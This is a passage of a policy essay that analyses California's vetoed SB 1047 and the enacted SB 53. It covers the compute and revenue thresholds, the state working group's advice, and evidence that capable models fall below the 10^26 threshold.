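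Supporters of SB 1047 objected that rules on how AI is used only work on people who obey them. Alexander granted that if a company fine-tunes OpenAI's model for legal work, the state could make that company responsible for safety. But if Meta gives away a powerful model and al-Qaeda fine-tunes it for terrorism, he asked, "Are we sure al-Qaeda will comply with California regulations?" Mowshowitz added that once a developer lets people download a model, the developer loses all control over what they do with it.

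This is a strong reply, and Lee's own article supports part of it. He wrote that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, so requiring every large model to stay safe would come close to banning large downloadable ones. Lee saw this as a reason not to regulate models, but someone who expects models to become dangerous enough would see it as a reason to have developers test them before release, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A reader of Lee's article commented that rules on systems are fine if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that the state should treat AI's components more like fissile material if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

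The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re: SB 1047* (2024) made a weaker version of the objection. It warned that a model designed to translate documents could end up controlling the power grid. A use-based law could deal with that case reasonably well by putting duties on the grid operator that installed the model.

Alexander's al-Qaeda example is a problem for SB 1047 as well, because the bill would have done nothing to stop terrorists from fine-tuning a small model that cost $20 million to train. The example shows why a state might want to regulate models before release, but not why it should regulate only the largest. It also does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, because a spam filter works whether or not the attacker obeys California law. But some attacks have no equivalent of a spam filter. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that getting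 materials and growing pathogens would remain the hard part of making a biological weapon, and anyone who doubts this has more reason to want safeguards on the model too.

The economist Samuel Hammond believed Newsom really wanted a law covering "all" models, big and small, and said the bill's opponents "will regret not accepting the narrow approach when they had the chance". Mowshowitz agreed, predicting that use-based regulation would most burden startups and academics, whom SB 1047 had exempted. Ball also feared this, though he disliked SB 1047. He noted that businesses seeking state contracts in California already had to document their every use of generative AI, and that American policymakers define "critical infrastructure" loosely enough to include casinos and ballparks.

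Hammond's warning seems to contradict the claim that Newsom would have vetoed anything broader. Mowshowitz could believe both because he expected Newsom to sign more rules on how AI is used but still reject strict rules on models.

Ball suggested that the two sides break SB 1047 into pieces and consider audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements one at a time. Newsom had rejected the bill for covering too little, and each piece would have covered even less, so the false-security claim would have applied to it more strongly. Ball did not mention this problem. Alexander doubted the plan for a different reason. He wrote that supporters had already weakened the bill, and that it was up to Ball to show that any of its opponents would accept a slightly weaker one.

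## What Newsom signed and what happened to model size, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, it covers only developers of the largest models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took too little computing to reach the legal threshold. The signing supports critics who doubted that Newsom wanted broader rules, but Anthropic's disclosure is evidence for part of his warning about what a size threshold would miss.

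### The working group's advice

The three experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Teri Olle, whose organization had co-sponsored the bill, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that the choice of leaders made her "skeptical that that's going to result in anything meaningful". Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people who build AI, and that if she had a conflict of interest, so did the big technology companies.

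In June 2025 the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It took no position on any bill, but it supplied some of the evidence that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. It described growing evidence that AI could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both were flagship models from leading companies, where supporters of SB 1047 had expected the danger to appear first.

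The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It advised against using training compute alone, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, and because compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model. Newer models also improve when they use more computing to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Distillation makes the relevant compute even harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues thought a compute threshold might work best as a simple first filter for finding developers to examine more closely.

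They found problems with the alternatives too. They considered thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable", since a small company can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek had in China. Thresholds based on tests for dangerous abilities would match the risk more closely, but experts had not settled which tests to trust. Developers also get the test results only after training, too late for rules about how to train, whereas they can estimate compute in advance. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which by default treats models trained with 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. The regulator can also consider other criteria, and a scientific panel can flag models below that threshold.

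If Newsom had really wanted use-based regulation, the working group was the obvious place to develop it. But Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on frontier models, which they said was how they understood his request. When some commenters on the draft asked for rules on particular uses, the group listed the subject as outside its scope. The group is unlikely to have misunderstood him, since the Office of the Governor's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), which announced the report, also described its task as analyzing frontier models and their risks.

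### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no test based on the cost of training, so cheaper computing will not take a model outside the law.

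The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the previous year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and involves a model providing expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When the company releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

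Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Money test | Training compute cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the main duties |
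| Model with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release it | No ban, but large developers publish their assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Who can change the compute threshold | A state agency | The legislature |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final votes. Some of the narrowing is directly relevant to Newsom's complaint about "smaller, specialized models". The law covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model built solely to design proteins would probably fall outside it, however much compute its developer used. SB 1047 would also have protected employees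 of covered companies who warned about smaller models, whereas SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk, which it defines as coming only from frontier models.

The law is also harder to adapt than the bill Newsom vetoed, although his veto message called adaptability critical. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. The department may suggest criteria based on what models can do. However, the statute also directs it to favor simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, which will tend to lead to definitions based on compute.

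Earlier versions of SB 53 were broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers responded to opponents by removing models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, and dropping audits due to start in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Newsom's office took part in the negotiations this time, since Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Wiener didn't say which changes it had wanted. But if Newsom was worried about smaller models, he could have pushed to keep some of them in the bill, and there is no sign that he did.

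Newsom signed SB 53 even though three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had criticized it with a version of his own objection to SB 1047. They complained that by exempting developers with less revenue, the bill neglected "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and they quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek.

By signing SB 53, Newsom accepted a law open to his own objection that SB 1047 would give a false sense of security. The objection applies whether he meant that SB 1047 covered only the largest models or that it regulated models instead of uses, because SB 53 does both. He could fairly answer that SB 53 burdens developers much less, and that an incomplete law is easier to accept when the burden is light. That would be a sensible position, but it would mean that he decided the matter in 2024 based on the burden on developers rather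 than the public's sense of security.

A better defense of SB 53 is that the legislature acknowledged the gap in the bill itself. It declared in the opening findings that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California may then need another law. Few people read legislative findings, but a governor who feared misleading the public could have drawn attention to this one.

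### What Newsom and the supporters said about it

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) told Californians that they could "have greater confidence that frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed". He did not mention smaller models or a false sense of security. In 2024 he had worried that a law on the largest models would make people too confident, but now he presented confidence as one of SB 53's benefits. He also praised the law for building public trust in his statement in the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

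Supporters did not draw attention to the change, and they had little reason to embarrass a governor who was signing their bill. While SB 53 awaited his signature, Wiener told Zeff that Newsom had "laid out a path, and we followed that path". This was only partly true of thresholds, because SB 53 combines compute with company revenue and the working group was wary of both, though it accepted that a revenue test could suit a law meant to spare startups. Wiener also called SB 1047 "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 "more of a transparency bill", which explains more convincingly why one failed and the other passed.

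Encode's Sunny Gandhi praised the law's "adaptability and flexible framework" in a statement quoted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The praise is odd, given that the state cannot change the thresholds without another vote. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, as saying that California had shown "it's possible to lead on AI safety without stifling progress". Neither discussed what the law left out.

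Olle had doubted the working group, but she later judged that it had helped produce something meaningful. In the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025), she said she was "thrilled" and that the state could now hold AI developers accountable. Her organization had co-sponsored SB 53, which gave her a reason to praise it, and some of her enthusiasm was for a planned public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also included.

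Newsom does not appear to have backed broader catastrophic-risk rules for smaller models in the 2026 session either. He may have been waiting for the Department of Technology's first recommendations. But he had two legislative sessions after the veto to propose such rules or ask Wiener for them, and his failure to do so is the best evidence so far for the consistency argument.

### Capable models below the threshold

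*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the strongest evidence yet that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that many had used "considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so these models would probably stay below the threshold even under SB 53's broad method of counting.

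Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, SB 53 may cover the company's most powerful models but miss others that are only slightly less powerful.

SB 1047 would have missed the same models. Even if its agency had lowered the compute threshold, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have met the bill's $100 million cost threshold only if computing cost more than $2 per 10^18 operations.

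According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The report doesn't describe the incident, so it is hard to say how serious the omission was. Anthropic had called the threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal is somewhat more credible because it would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

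Newsom was therefore right that a law based on size could miss models about as capable as the ones it covered. But he had described small, specialized models, and a general-purpose Claude model from one of the world's leading AI companies is neither specialized nor small in any ordinary sense. It falls below the threshold because developers now need less compute to reach the same performance. A legislature could cover many such models by lowering the threshold, which is roughly what supporters who wanted to start with the largest models and widen the law later had in mind.

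The disclosure still counts against the partial-protection argument. If the law misses most of a leading company's new models little more than a year after it passed, it removes less risk than its supporters probably expected. The practical loss may be smaller than this suggests, since Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that it already published detailed safety reports about its models. But SB 53 does not require Anthropic to keep publishing them for models below the threshold.

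There is less evidence on small, specialized models, and the best example predates the veto. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, researchers in 2022 took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that might be deadlier than any known agent. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals from these designs. But this system is much closer to what Newsom described than any Claude model is, and a threshold of 10^25 would not cover such a system either.

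Lawmakers had a partial precedent for dealing with specialized systems. The 2023 White House order that used the 10^26 figure also set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That lower threshold would not have covered the drug-design system, which worked with chemicals, but it shows that a compute threshold can depend on a model's purpose. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 included it, and Newsom didn't ask for it in either of his messages.

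Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, could open another gap. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses to train and modify its own model, but does not mention the computing used to train the larger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) is sympathetic to compute thresholds but concedes that they are "imprecise". Bommasani and colleagues identified the accounting problem but did not measure how dangerous distilled models are. Their report is good evidence that a dangerous small model could fall outside the law, but not that one already has.

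### Whether people felt safer

Nobody appears to have published a poll or study that tests whether SB 53 made Californians feel safer or less interested in further rules. The available surveys predate the law. The Economic Security Project cited a Gallup poll from spring 2025 in which 80 percent of adults preferred safety and security to speed in AI development. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cited, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. Researchers could use these figures as a rough baseline, but a change since then could have many causes other than SB 53.

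A proper test would ask Californians which models they think the law covers and compare their confidence in AI safety with that of people in states without such a law. It would also have to check whether people who overestimate the law's coverage are less likely to support a broader law, since reassurance alone does no harm.

By December 2026, someone who read Newsom's signing message might reasonably have assumed that "frontier AI models" included all the leading Claude models, although most of the year's releases did not meet the legal definition. This is very close to the mistake Newsom predicted in 2024, and his own wording made it easier to make. It is unknown whether anyone made this mistake or behaved differently as a result.

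People can also be misled about AI safety when there is no law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that companies' voluntary safety documents varied so much in detail that they could create "the false impression" that some models were safer than others. SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries for their frontier models, but it sets no standard for how thorough the underlying assessments must be, so it may only partly correct that impression.
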